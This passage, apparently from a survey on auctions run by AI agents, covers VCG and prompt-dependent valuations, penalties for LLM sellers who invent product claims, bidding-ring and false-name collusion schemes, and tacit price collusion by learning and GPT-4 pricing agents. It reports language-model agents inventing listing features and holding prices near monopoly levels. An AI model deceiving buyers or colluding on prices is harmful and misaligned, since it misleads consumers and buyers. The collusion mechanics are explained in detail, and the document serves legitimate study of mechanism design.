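Some false figures will come from incompetence. Each agent had instructions not to accept a contract that loses money, but one side accepted such a contract in 19.2 per cent of negotiations with the weakest models, compared with 0.6 per cent in the middle tier and none with the flagships. In 29 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the seller accepted less than its cost, although that cost was in its prompt. An agent that makes this mistake could also misstate its principal's cost without intending to deceive.

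### Does VCG fail when preferences depend on the prompt?

The same model can value the same outcomes differently under two prompts. Suppose an agent prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b* under one prompt, and *b* to *a* under another. A theorem in Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, states that in any VCG auction with at least two such agents, some assignment of prompts stops truthful reporting from being a dominant strategy for at least one of them. In the proof, the agent gains by reporting the valuation it would have had under the other prompt.

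The proof has a sign error in the payment. It charges an agent

the others' value with the agent present − the others' value without it.

The VCG payment has the opposite sign from the formula in the proof. In the sale with values 90, 65 and 40, the other bidders would get 65 from the item if the highest bidder were absent, and get 0 when it is present, so VCG charges the winner 65. The formula in the proof charges −65, so the winner would receive 65 for taking the item, and bidders would exaggerate their values.

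Once the sign is corrected, the usual proof that VCG rewards truthful reports holds for any valuation a prompt might produce. A different prompt can change which report is truthful, but it cannot make a false report more profitable than the truthful one. The proof with the wrong sign does not establish the theorem.

Guo also worries that if the valuation changes with the wording of the prompt, there may be no single true figure to report, whatever formula is used.

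An agent's true cost is its principal's cost, which does not change with the agent's prompt. Suppose a job would cost a supplier 60. Its agent reports 60 under one prompt and 75 under another, which stresses that the firm must not sell itself cheaply. If the next-lowest bid is 70, reporting 75 loses the supplier a profitable job, so the payment rule still rewards reporting the true cost. The delegation failed because the agent did not act on its principal's cost. The supplier bears the loss and can rewrite the prompt.

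This reply works only if the principal has a cost figure to give the agent. Many firms would ask the agent to work out the cost, including the value of keeping a crew free for other jobs. If two reasonable prompts then produce estimates of 60 and 75, nobody can say which report is true. Failed delegation also hurts the buyer, who pays more or sees the job go to a more expensive supplier. The supplier also does not control the whole prompt, because the agent reads the tender documents too, and their wording could shift its estimate.

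Delegation can also hide a lie by the principal. If a firm tells its agent that a job costs 75 when it costs 60, and the agent faithfully reports 75, the agent would pass a test like Albayaydh and Zhao's, which checks only whether the bid matches the figure in the prompt. The firm gains nothing from this in a second-price auction, but it might in bargaining. Liang and Xu varied how patient the prompt told an agent to be and held fixed what delay cost its principal. Five of the nine models earned more as buyers, on average, when the prompt understated the principal's patience.

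As a remedy, Guo proposes obviously strategy-proof auctions, in which the worst result of acting honestly at any step is at least as good as the best result of deviating there. The procurement clock has this property. Suppose the price stands at 80 and a supplier's cost is 60. If the supplier leaves now, it is certain to earn nothing. If it stays, it can't lose money, because it can still leave at 60. It can see this without predicting what its rivals will do, which may be why clocks reduce mistakes.

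The remedy does not eliminate mistakes. Guo bounds the chance of a departure from honest play by adding two terms, the agent's errors within the few steps it can foresee and the chance that a change of prompt reverses its preference. For GPT-4 these are 0.138 and 0.019, so up to about one action in six could depart from honest play. For Claude 3 Opus the total is 0.127. The estimates come from 500 instances of general strategy games, not from procurement auctions, and both models are old.

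### Penalties when the buyer cannot check the claim

Sometimes a buyer can neither choose a rule that rewards the truth nor verify what a seller says. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in an online marketplace where language-model agents write product listings. The agents lie by inventing product features, such as "organic", rather than by misreporting costs.

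Telling the agents to be honest helped little. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims that the models added to their listings were unsupported by the product's record, even when the models were told to be honest. When the prompt also pushed the agent to win at all costs, the rate ranged from 43 to 93 per cent across six wordings of the honesty instruction.

The platform never learns which claims are true. It sees only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. In each round, it lowers a seller's reputation by

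*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the share of buyers who complain and *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. Reputation recovers gradually, and a seller with a low reputation gets fewer customers.

The tolerance *τ* protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. If honest sellers are the largest group, their complaint rates cluster at the low end of the distribution, so the platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from that cluster and add a margin. The factor *λ* makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less and so complain less often when misled. The platform cannot observe this effect, so it has to assume its size. The platform chooses the overall severity *c*.

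Yang and colleagues use a *τ* of about 0.075 and a *λ* of about 3.6. If 5 per cent of buyers complain, the seller pays no penalty. If 17.5 per cent complain, the excess over *τ* is 0.10. A seller with the highest reputation then loses 0.46*c*, and one with a reputation close to zero loses about 0.10*c*.

They tested the design in simulated markets built from real product catalogues, with 30 merchants per market and 30 random draws of the market. The merchants ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. On all four models, the design gave consumers and honest sellers the best combined result of the policies compared. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this design, compared with 89 to 96 per cent under the other penalties.

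But the penalty alone hardly changed how much the agents lied. It protected consumers mainly by taking customers away from liars. The agents became more honest only when a drop in their reputation triggered a note in their prompt telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider their recent actions. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect. In the version where the note stays in the prompt, the penalty and note together cut the share of invented claims by 57 and 62 percentage points on the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points on the two closed ones. However, the note is part of the seller's own agent, so a firm that profits from its agent's lies could leave it out.

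A seller could also try to lie only as much as the tolerance allows. Agents told to do this misjudged the limit, and 47 to 77 per cent of their added claims were false, so they lost reputation anyway. A seller that calculated perfectly could get away with some lies, and the penalty stops working altogether when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

That limit is a serious problem for cost reports. A customer may notice that a jacket is not waterproof, but a buyer who pays 82.5 for a job because the supplier claimed a cost of 75 has no obvious reason to complain. A supplier that overstated its cost would therefore receive no more complaints than an honest one, and its penalty would be zero. The buyer would need a better signal, such as audits of some suppliers' accounts after they finish the work. The tolerance would then have to cover honest disagreements about how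 to count overheads.

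## What does a group of bidders gain by pooling bids or cost information?

The second-price rule rewards truthful bids from a supplier that acts alone, but a bidding ring changes several bids at once. Suppose the two cheapest of the five suppliers with costs 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 agree that only the one with cost 60 will bid. The buyer then pays 80 instead of 70. If the supplier with cost 80 joins them and also stays out, the buyer pays 90.

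A ring gains only if it contains the two lowest-cost suppliers. If the suppliers with costs 60 and 80 form a ring, the one with cost 70 still bids and the price stays at 70. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) shows this for sales, where the ring needs the two bidders who value the item most. The results carry over to procurement, with costs in place of values.

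### Why cheating does not pay in a second-price ring

A ring has to find out which member has the lowest cost, and members might lie about it. Graham and Marshall describe a knockout auction that solves this problem. The ring hires an outsider, called the ring centre, who first pays every member the same fixed sum. Each member then gives the centre a sealed report of its cost. The centre sends the member with the lowest report to bid that figure in the real auction and tells the rest not to bid. If the chosen member wins and the buyer pays more than the second-lowest report in the ring, the member gives the centre the difference.

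In the ring of two, the supplier with cost 60 receives 80 from the buyer, hands over 10 and keeps 70, which is what it would have received without the ring. Its gain from the ring is therefore the fixed sum, which the centre sets to break even over many auctions.

The supplier with cost 70 could try to become the chosen bidder by reporting 55. It would then receive 80, hand over 20 and keep 60 for a job that costs it 70. It could also ignore the centre and bid in the real auction, but a bid of 70 loses to the bid of 60, and a bid below 60 wins the job at a loss of 10.

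Larger rings earn more. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 50 and 110, as before. A ring gains whenever at least two members have costs below the cheapest outsider's. On the scale from 0 to 1, a ring of *k* among *n* suppliers gains on average

1/(*n* − *k* + 1) − 1/(*n* + 1) − *k*/(*n*(*n* + 1)).

| Ring members (of 5 suppliers) | Ring's average gain | Average gain per member |
|---|---|---|
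| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 40 | 8 |

For comparison, a supplier that competes honestly earns 2 per auction on average, counting the auctions it loses. Graham and Marshall prove that each member's gain rises with the size of the ring if the reserve price is fixed, so members want every serious competitor to join. The ring members and auctioneers they interviewed confirmed that rings invite such competitors. One retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring.

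*Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) shows that a ring of bidders in a second-price auction can work even if its members never learn who won or at what price. Before the auction, the member with the lowest cost buys the right to bid, paying what that right would be worth to the member with the second-lowest cost. Against three outside bidders, the right is worth 7.2 to a supplier with cost 60 and 3.0 to one with cost 70, so the first supplier pays 3.0. The second has no reason to understate its cost to win the right, because it would pay 7.2 for something worth 3.0 to it.

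A weakness of these rings is that the supplier with cost 70 loses nothing by breaking its promise, although it earns nothing either. If its agent bids 70, the price falls back to 70. Graham and Marshall also note that their knockout does not stop two members from forming a smaller ring inside the ring, or the chosen bidder from tipping off the auctioneer.

### Why cheating does pay in a first-price ring

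In a first-price auction, the ring gains only if its lowest-cost member raises its own bid, which makes that bid easier to undercut. Suppose all five suppliers form a ring and the one with cost 60 bids the reserve price of 110. The supplier with cost 70 can bid 109, win and make a profit of 39. In a second-price auction, the supplier with cost 60 could still bid 60, so the supplier with cost 70 would have to bid less than that to win.

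Smaller rings have the same problem. Suppose the suppliers with costs 60 and 70 form a ring, while the three outsiders don't know about it and bid according to the formula for five bidders. The supplier with cost 60 now has three rivals to beat instead of four, so its best bid rises from 70 to 72.50. The supplier with cost 70 could undercut that by bidding 72 and win about half the time, for an expected profit of 1. Without the ring, a bid of 72 would have lost to the bid of 70.

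Marshall and Marx prove that in a first-price auction, a ring that faces outside competitors cannot suppress the bids of all but one of its members if it can only recommend bids and arrange payments. To discourage undercutting, the member with the lowest cost has to bid lower than it would like. To keep that member from raising its bid, another member must sometimes bid just above it.

A ring that controls its members' bids, for instance by submitting them itself, can suppress competition among them in a first-price auction too. Every member must still expect to gain by joining, but Marshall and Marx could check this only in particular cases, such as a ring of two facing one outside bidder. Members can also cheat by bidding through another company, which reduces what a ring can earn in a first-price auction but not in a second-price auction.

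Collusion is also possible in first-price auctions without such control. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* proposes a self-enforcing ring for a single first-price auction. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, non-binding talk between two human bidders before the auction dramatically affected the results.

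Some rings avoid side payments because they leave evidence. *Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) found that such a ring can do no better than have its members submit identical bids. *Bidding Clubs in First-Price Auctions* explains that all members bid the reserve price and the tie-breaking rule picks the winner. If the five suppliers all bid 110 and the buyer draws lots, the job costs 80 on average and the ring earns 30. With side payments, the supplier with cost 60 always does the job and the ring has 50 to share. The buyer pays 110 either way, but the job costs 20 more on average to do when the bids are identical.

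A ring that meets often can also divide contracts among its members instead of sharing money. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) examines school milk contracts in Florida and Texas, where courts convicted suppliers of rigging bids in the 1980s. One cartel divided the market among its members, while the other also used side payments. Pesendorfer found both arrangements almost optimal for the cartels, provided there were enough contracts to divide.

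### Reporting costs that are too low

With several lots, suppliers can also profit by jointly understating their costs. Suppose a buyer uses the VCG mechanism for two lots. A large supplier can do both for 100, and two small suppliers can each do one for 70. If everyone reports truthfully, the large supplier wins and receives 140, the cost of using the two small suppliers instead.

If both small suppliers report 10, they win because their total of 20 is below 100. VCG pays each of them the lowest total available without it, 100, minus the other's report of 10. Each receives 90 and makes a profit of 20. The buyer pays 180 instead of 140, and the work uses resources worth 140 instead of 100.

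| Report of small supplier A | Report of small supplier B | A's profit | B's profit | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| 10 | 70 | −40 | 20 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 180 |

Each small supplier profits from its partner's false report rather than its own. If it understates its cost alone, it is paid only 30 for a job that costs it 70. If its partner reports 10, it earns a profit of 20 whether it reports 10 or 70 itself, so neither has a reason to back out. But either could report 70 and leave the other with a loss, without reducing its own profit. The two also need to know roughly what the large supplier will bid, because if it offered both lots for 60, each small supplier would be paid 50 and lose 20.

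Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) give examples, some in procurement, where additional colluding bidders make the result much worse for the buyer under VCG but not under a first-price rule. In a first-price auction, the small suppliers would each receive the 10 they bid. *Leveraging Collusion In Combinatorial Auctions* states more generally that with just two goods and two colluders who know something about the others' values, VCG offers no useful guarantee of efficiency or revenue.

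This form of collusion depends on the large supplier's package offer. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, study VCG sales of identical items to bidders who each want one. In these sales, colluders gain only by holding back bids, and they never win more items than they would have won by bidding honestly. The procurement equivalent is an ordinary bidding ring, whose members stay out of the auction to raise the price.

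### One bidder posing as two

In the road example, bidding under two names raised a firm's payment. It can also win a firm work that it should have lost. Suppose the two small suppliers are a single firm. Under its own name it would report 140 and lose to the large supplier. If it registers two companies and has each report 10, it collects 180 and makes a profit of 40, with no partner who might break an agreement.

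Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara identify a condition under which VCG is safe from false names. In procurement terms, no bidder may become more valuable to the buyer when other bidders are present. The example violates this condition. The first company alone saves the buyer nothing, because no one else offers just the other lot, but once it is present, the second company saves the buyer 80. They also prove that no auction for combinations of lots can both always pick the cheapest combination and always be safe from false names. The problem disappears with a single lot, since a second name only adds a rival bid.

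False names can also hurt a ring, since a firm that joins Graham and Marshall's ring under two names collects the fixed sum twice. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) shows that any second-price ring can be exploited this way if its best-placed bidder always wins and the members share the whole gain. Members are therefore safer in a ring where they can verify one another's identity than in a ring of anonymous agents.

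Sun and colleagues point out that a registry tying each agent's identity to a cryptographic key does nothing by itself to limit what someone gains by creating more identities. The buyer needs either to find out who owns the bidding companies or to make each identity expensive to create.

### What pooled cost information is worth

Suppliers can also share cost information and still bid separately. Suppose one of the five suppliers in a first-price auction learns what the other four will bid, without their suspecting it. It bids just under the lowest of those four bids whenever that price covers its cost. Averaged over all possible costs, its profit rises from 2 to 4.4 per auction, and the buyer pays 71.6 instead of 70.

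If all five suppliers learn one another's costs and keep competing, the one with the lowest cost bids just under the second-lowest cost, so the price is still 70 on average. Sharing costs therefore does not by itself raise the average price in a single auction. But a ring that knows its members' costs can choose the lowest-cost member to win and set that member's bid without a knockout. It can also tell more easily whether a member had a reason to cheat.

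Sharing information can also have a legitimate use. When several firms are unsure how hard a site will be to dig, the lowest bidder is often the one that most underestimated the work. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2008), in *Bidding rings and the winner's curse*, note that a ring lets its members pool such information and decide sensibly whether to invest. However, members may not want to reveal what they know, which may make the ring inefficient.

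### How buyers use rivals' reports, and how suppliers can defeat them

A buyer can use one supplier's report to set another's price. The economist Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition in 1985 for regulated local monopolies. Each firm receives the average cost of comparable firms elsewhere. Suppose three similar firms each maintain a different town's roads, at costs of 68, 70 and 72. Each receives the average of the other two firms' costs, so they receive 71, 70 and 69. A firm that cuts its cost keeps the saving, and overstating its cost doesn't raise its own price.

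But if all three firms add 30 to their reports, all three prices rise by 30. No firm can gain by reporting its true cost again, because its own report still has no effect on what it receives. The agreement therefore needs no punishment, but a firm's only reason to keep it is that doing so benefits the others.

In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a buyer can sometimes do better by comparing suppliers' cost reports. Suppose a buyer needs one job from each of two suppliers. Each job costs 60 or 80 with equal probability, and the two costs match 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because both suppliers buy the same steel. If the buyer paid each supplier its reported cost, a supplier with cost 60 would report 80 and gain 20.

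The buyer can prevent this by attaching a bet to the higher report. A supplier that reports 80 receives 80, plus 7 if the other also reports 80, or minus 28 if the other reports 60. For a supplier whose cost really is 80, the bet is worth

0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 28 = 0.

If its cost is 60, the other supplier's cost is probably 60 too, so the bet is worth

0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 28 = −21.

By lying, the supplier gains 20 on the price but loses 21 on the bet, so it ends up 1 worse off. The buyer therefore pays each supplier its cost on average and avoids the extra profit that Myerson's auction must leave to low-cost suppliers.

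The scheme works only if the buyer knows how likely the suppliers' costs are to match and the suppliers can bear the losses. Among honest suppliers with a cost of 80, one in five loses 28. If the costs matched only 55 per cent of the time, deterring the same lie would require a bet that pays more than 90 for a win and charges more than 110 for a loss.

Suppliers can also defeat the cross-check by agreeing always to report 80. Their reports then match, so each wins its bet and receives 87, although the average cost is 70. Neither gains by deviating, because a supplier that reports 60 receives only 60. Two agents could even settle on this pattern without an agreement, since reporting 80 is best for each if it expects the other to do the same. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in 2000 that when suppliers with correlated reports can coordinate, the buyer must generally leave them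 some profit again. A cross-check is therefore safe only to the extent that the suppliers do not coordinate.

### A shared tool as the ring centre

Rivals that use the same pricing tool can pool information without contacting one another. Each firm uploads its costs and past bids, and the tool's vendor uses the combined data to recommend a bid to each.

The tool's value to a ring depends on what its users let it control. If it only predicts rivals' bids, its clients gain the kind of advantage that raised one supplier's profit from 2 to 4.4. If it recommends bids that maximise the clients' joint profit, it acts as the ring centre. For the suppliers with costs 60, 70 and 80 in a second-price auction, it would recommend that the first bid 60 and the others stay out, and the buyer would pay 90.

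In a first-price auction, a client could undercut the tool's recommended bid. Marshall and Marx found that a ring in such an auction needs control over its members' bids, and the vendor has that control if the firms let the tool submit bids for them. The vendor could also replace side payments by charging winners higher fees or by spreading contracts among clients over time. The clients may not know this is happening, and whether they are liable is a separate legal question.

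### What protects the buyer, and at what price

A lower reserve price limits what a ring can charge. When the ring includes every supplier, the reserve is effectively a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the lowest-cost member. Suppose the job is worth 110 to the buyer and costs are again spread evenly between 50 and 110.

| Reserve price | Buyer's average gain, five honest suppliers | Buyer's average gain, ring of all five | Chance of no contract |
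|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | 40.3 | 29.1 | 3% |
| 68 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 17% |

The buyer's best reserve against the ring is about 68 instead of 80. Lowering it to 68 costs the buyer 2 on average if the suppliers are honest and gains the buyer about 6 if they form a complete ring, so the lower reserve is worthwhile if the buyer thinks the chance of such a ring is above roughly one in four. The buyer must also be willing to go without the job one time in six, which is difficult for a hospital that needs drugs.

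A well-chosen reserve can remove most of the reason to form a ring. With a reserve of 68, a member of the complete ring expects to earn about 1.8 per auction, almost exactly what it would expect from competing honestly with a reserve of 80. Graham and Marshall calculate that with fewer than five bidders and evenly spread values, all of the bidders would be better off if they competed and the auctioneer knew they were competing. But once the reserve is set, each bidder still gains by joining a ring, so they may form one and all end up worse off.

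Buyers can also switch from the second-price to the first-price rule, which gives ring members a reason to cheat. This helps most when the ring cannot control its members' bids and the auction does not repeat. However, under the first-price rule, suppliers no longer do best by reporting their true costs. Shah and colleagues found that some language models also make larger bidding errors under this rule. The falling-price clock may reduce such errors, but it offers no extra protection from rings. Graham and Marshall find that an auctioneer facing a ring earns the same on average in a rising-price auction as in a sealed second-price one. The ring keeps a second member in the bidding for a while so that the auctioneer cannot recognise the ring.

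The information a buyer publishes can also affect how well a ring works. In a first-price auction with outside bidders, a ring has difficulty enforcing its rules if members can't see who won, because a losing member doesn't know whether an outsider or a cheating member beat it. Marshall and Marx show in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that details such as how bidders register and what they learn during the auction can block some kinds of collusion or unintentionally make them easier. Secrecy has a drawback for public buyers, since citizens and losing suppliers also use published results to check the award.

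When buying several lots, the buyer can cap the winners' combined payment at the cheapest rival offer. The two small suppliers that reported 10 each would then lose money, because they would share at most 100 for work that costs them 140. So would a single firm that tried the same thing under two names. But with the cap, a winner's payment may depend on its own report, so truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy.

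A buyer who guards only against large rings may still be exposed to small ones. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) studies auctions for space in blockchain records, where the auctioneer may join the coalition. It shows that, under a mild assumption about ties, if some coalition can exploit an auction rule, the auctioneer and just two bidders can too. The result does not cover rings that exclude the auctioneer, but it is relevant to a platform that runs tenders and also sells bidding agents.

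### Using a guess about who is colluding

Kudva and colleagues let the auctioneer use a program that predicts, perhaps wrongly, which bidders are colluding. Their auction sells identical items at one price, which it sets using only the lower bids of the presumed honest bidders. Those lower bids all lose. Presumed honest bidders who bid above the price buy first, and suspected colluders can buy any remaining items at the same price.

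No bidder can get a better price by changing a winning bid, and suspected colluders cannot influence the price at all. If the predictions of who is colluding are perfect, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy even for the colluders. If the predictions are wrong, it is still dominant for honest bidders, including those under suspicion. If the program flags nobody, the auction is the same as VCG.

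The simulations used 10 items and 110 bidders. The table compares the revenue of VCG without collusion to the revenue when 90 per cent of bidders collude.

| Auction | Values spread evenly | Exponential values (a few very high) |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 49% | 39% |
| Kudva and colleagues' auction, perfect predictions | at least 93% | at least 80% |

Labelling bidders helped even when the labels were assigned by coin toss. Kudva and colleagues measured revenue, total welfare and the welfare of honest bidders, and took the worst result at any level of collusion. With evenly spread values, the coin-toss version kept at least 80 per cent of the collusion-free level on all three measures, compared with 49 per cent for VCG and 24 per cent for a fixed posted price. With exponentially distributed values, the figures were 57, 39 and 38 per cent.

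According to these bounds, wrongly suspecting an honest bidder does more harm than missing a colluder, so an auctioneer should label a bidder a colluder only on fairly strong evidence. The guarantees also require the auctioneer to know how bidders' values are distributed and to correctly identify more honest bidders than there are items.

A procurement version would take its price from the unsuspected suppliers and offer them the work first. If the buyer suspected the suppliers with costs of 60 and 70, the job might go to a supplier with a cost of 80, which would use 20 more in resources than giving it to the supplier with a cost of 60. Kudva and colleagues did not test procurement or sales of differing lots. Mislabeling a few bidders as suspected or unsuspected would also do much more harm in a tender with five bidders than in a sale with 110.

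## Do AI pricing agents reach high prices without communicating?

A bidding ring has to agree on who will bid. Sellers who post prices and meet repeatedly can sometimes collude tacitly instead.

### Why repetition can hold prices up

Suppose *n* sellers offer identical goods at a unit cost of 60, and customers buy ten units a day at any price up to 110. If every seller charges 110, together they earn 500 a day. If one seller lowers its price to 109, it takes all the customers and earns 490. When sellers compete only once, each gains by undercutting the others until the price falls to cost.

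Now let the sellers meet every day. Each charges 110 as long as all the others have done so, and charges 60 for ever once anyone has cut. Let Π be the sellers' total daily profit at the shared price, and δ the value today of one unit of profit tomorrow. A seller that never cuts its price earns

Π/*n* + δΠ/*n* + δ²Π/*n* + … = Π/(*n*(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts earns at most Π today and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is at least as good if Π/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

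δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For the threat of a permanent price war to keep prices high, each of two sellers must value profit tomorrow at least 0.5 times as much as the same profit today. The minimum rises to 0.8 with five sellers and 0.9 with ten. The threat is credible because a seller that raises its price alone, while the others charge 60, sells nothing.

Where prices change daily, this condition is easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, δ is about 0.9997, which is high enough to sustain collusion among more than 3,000 sellers. For a tender held once a year, δ is only about 0.91. Slow detection makes collusion harder to sustain. If a cheat can take the whole market for *k* periods before its rivals notice, δ*ᵏ* has to reach 1 − 1/*n*. For five suppliers in a yearly tender, that threshold is 0.8, so they could still deter cheating that stays hidden for two years (δ² ≈ 0.83) but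 not for three (δ³ ≈ 0.75).

The price war can deter undercutting without lasting forever. A seller that undercuts gains *n* − 1 times its usual share of the profit, then loses one share in each period of the war, so the war has to last more than *n* − 1 periods.

Π drops out of the condition, so the same threat can support any price between 60 and 110. Bichler and colleagues point out that the theory describes which outcomes sellers can sustain but does not predict which one they will reach. The theory also fails if everyone knows which day is the last. Sellers have no threat to make on that day, so prices fall to cost. That removes the threat on the day before, and so on back to the first day.

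### The profit-gain index

To compare markets, economists measure how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level, meaning the most that the sellers could earn if one owner controlled them all. The profit-gain index is

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when profit is at the competitive level and 1 when it is at the monopoly level. In the market above, the competitive profit is zero, so sellers who all charge 85 have an index of 0.5.

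A price index replaces the profits in the formula with prices. It can differ from the profit index, because a seller that charges more than the monopoly price has a price index above 1 but earns less profit than it would at the monopoly price.

### Learning algorithms before language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple pricing programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. After a price cut, the programs went through a limited phase of punishment and then gradually returned to the high price. The result held when costs or demand differed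 between sellers and when the number of sellers changed.

Critics doubt that this would happen outside a simulation. Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and a rival can easily exploit a firm that uses it. Fish and colleagues cite *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) as one source of this objection. Critics also argue that the high prices come from poor learning. Two programs may charge high prices because neither has tried undercutting often enough to learn that it is profitable, and such prices would disappear once the software improved. The title of Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), *Collusion by mistake*, reflects this suspicion.

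An algorithm called UCB can make this mistake. It favours prices that have done well and prices it has rarely tried. When Bichler and colleagues had two copies of it sell identical goods, their prices were still 93 per cent of the way from cost to the ceiling after ten million rounds, even though either copy could have nearly doubled its profit in a single round by charging slightly less.

The main reply to this charge is that the programs punish price cuts. A failure to discover undercutting would not explain why they cut their own prices after a rival's cut and then raise them again. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, found the same pattern in a harder setting, where the sellers could not observe one another perfectly. Low prices triggered price wars that were harsh at first and then faded. A fall in demand could also trigger one, even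 when no seller had undercut the others.

The evidence that pricing agents reach high prices without communicating is weaker for other algorithms. Bichler and colleagues ran all 28 pairings of seven standard learning algorithms, each with ten random starts, in a market for identical goods where the cheapest seller gets every customer. The price ended at or near cost in 25 pairings. PPO, which explicitly maximises long-run profit, reached competitive prices in five of its seven pairings, so maximising long-run profit does not produce high prices by itself. The experiment does not overturn the results of Calvano and colleagues, because their market was less competitive. Its products differed, so a seller that undercut its rival gained only some of the rival's customers.

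Slow learning does not protect customers either. In pairs where neither algorithm used its rival's price to calculate what other prices would have earned, prices took a median of 600,000 rounds to settle near cost, or about 68 years at one price change an hour.

### Two sellers running on GPT-4

Language models can price a product from the first round without being trained for the task. Fish and colleagues tested whether these models also reach high prices. Their main runs, made in December 2023 and January 2024, used an old model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The August 2026 revision of the paper adds runs on GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

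Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues had five models each price a product without competition. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs and the other four models never found it, so the researchers chose GPT-4 for both sellers.

The market is the one that Calvano and colleagues used. Each unit costs 1 to make. A seller charging *p* has an attractiveness of *w* = exp(4(2 − *p*)), and the first seller's sales are

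100 × *w*₁ ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 1),

where the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. The competitive price is 1.47, which earns each seller 22.29 per round. The monopoly price is 1.92, which earns each 33.75. In some runs Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10, in case the model reacts to the size of the numbers.

The condition for sustaining high prices looks a little different when products differ, because a price war no longer wipes out all profit. If *M* is a seller's profit at the shared high price, *D* its best profit from undercutting once and *N* its competitive profit, then the sellers need

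δ ≥ (*D* − *M*)/(*D* − *N*).

When the price is at the monopoly level, a seller's most profitable undercut is to about 1.66, which earns 41.2. The threshold is therefore (41.2 − 33.75)/(41.2 − 22.29), or about 0.39, lower than the 0.5 that two sellers of identical goods need.

Fish and colleagues gave both sellers the same prompt and did not tell them when the run would end. They wrote two endings for the prompt's opening paragraph. In one, they repeated that profit is the goal and added "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times for 300 rounds and took the results from the last 50 rounds.

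Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The model learned the same thing about demand from both prompts. When asked directly, agents with either prompt answered in 20 out of 20 trials that pricing below the competitor increases sales.

| Sellers | Average price | Price index | Profit per seller | Profit-gain index |
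|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 0.48 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 0.47 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 0.70 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 1 | 33.75 | 1 |

Prices in the GPT-5.2 runs were well above the competitive level, which Fish and colleagues read as confirmation. However, GPT-5.2 captured less than half of the possible gain in profit, whereas GPT-4 had come close to monopoly profit under the same prompt. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 throughout would have reached an index of 0.89, so the actual prices must have varied over time, between runs or between the two sellers, and this variation reduced their profit.

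The third row of the table shows a test of whether patience matters. Fish and colleagues told the agents to prefer profit received sooner, and prices hardly changed. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the prompt did not say how much more to value earlier profit. Perfectly rational sellers could also hold the monopoly price in this market even if they valued profit in the next round at only 0.4 times profit in the current one.

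Prices also stayed high when one seller had a better product, and when one seller used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt. With different prompts, the seller using the undercutting prompt earned more than its rival, and the seller using the profit prompt charged less than it did when both used the profit prompt. So near-monopoly profits depended on both firms choosing the profit prompt.

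### Price wars in the agents' plans

Fish and colleagues looked for the reasons behind the agents' prices in their written plans. They split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. An automatic comparison of meanings classed 221 of these as warnings to avoid one, and about 60 per cent of the warnings came from agents given the profit prompt.

A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the warnings mattered. They rewound each run to an early round, erased the agent's notes and replaced its plan with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". Over 3,024 such trials, the next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. With sentences in favor of undercutting, the next price was 0.038 lower.

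| Sentence placed in the plan | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Each sentence had a larger effect on agents whose own prompt leaned the other way, as expected if the agents were already acting on the idea that matched their prompt. The written plans therefore influence prices, but the change of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and erasing the notes may account for part of it.

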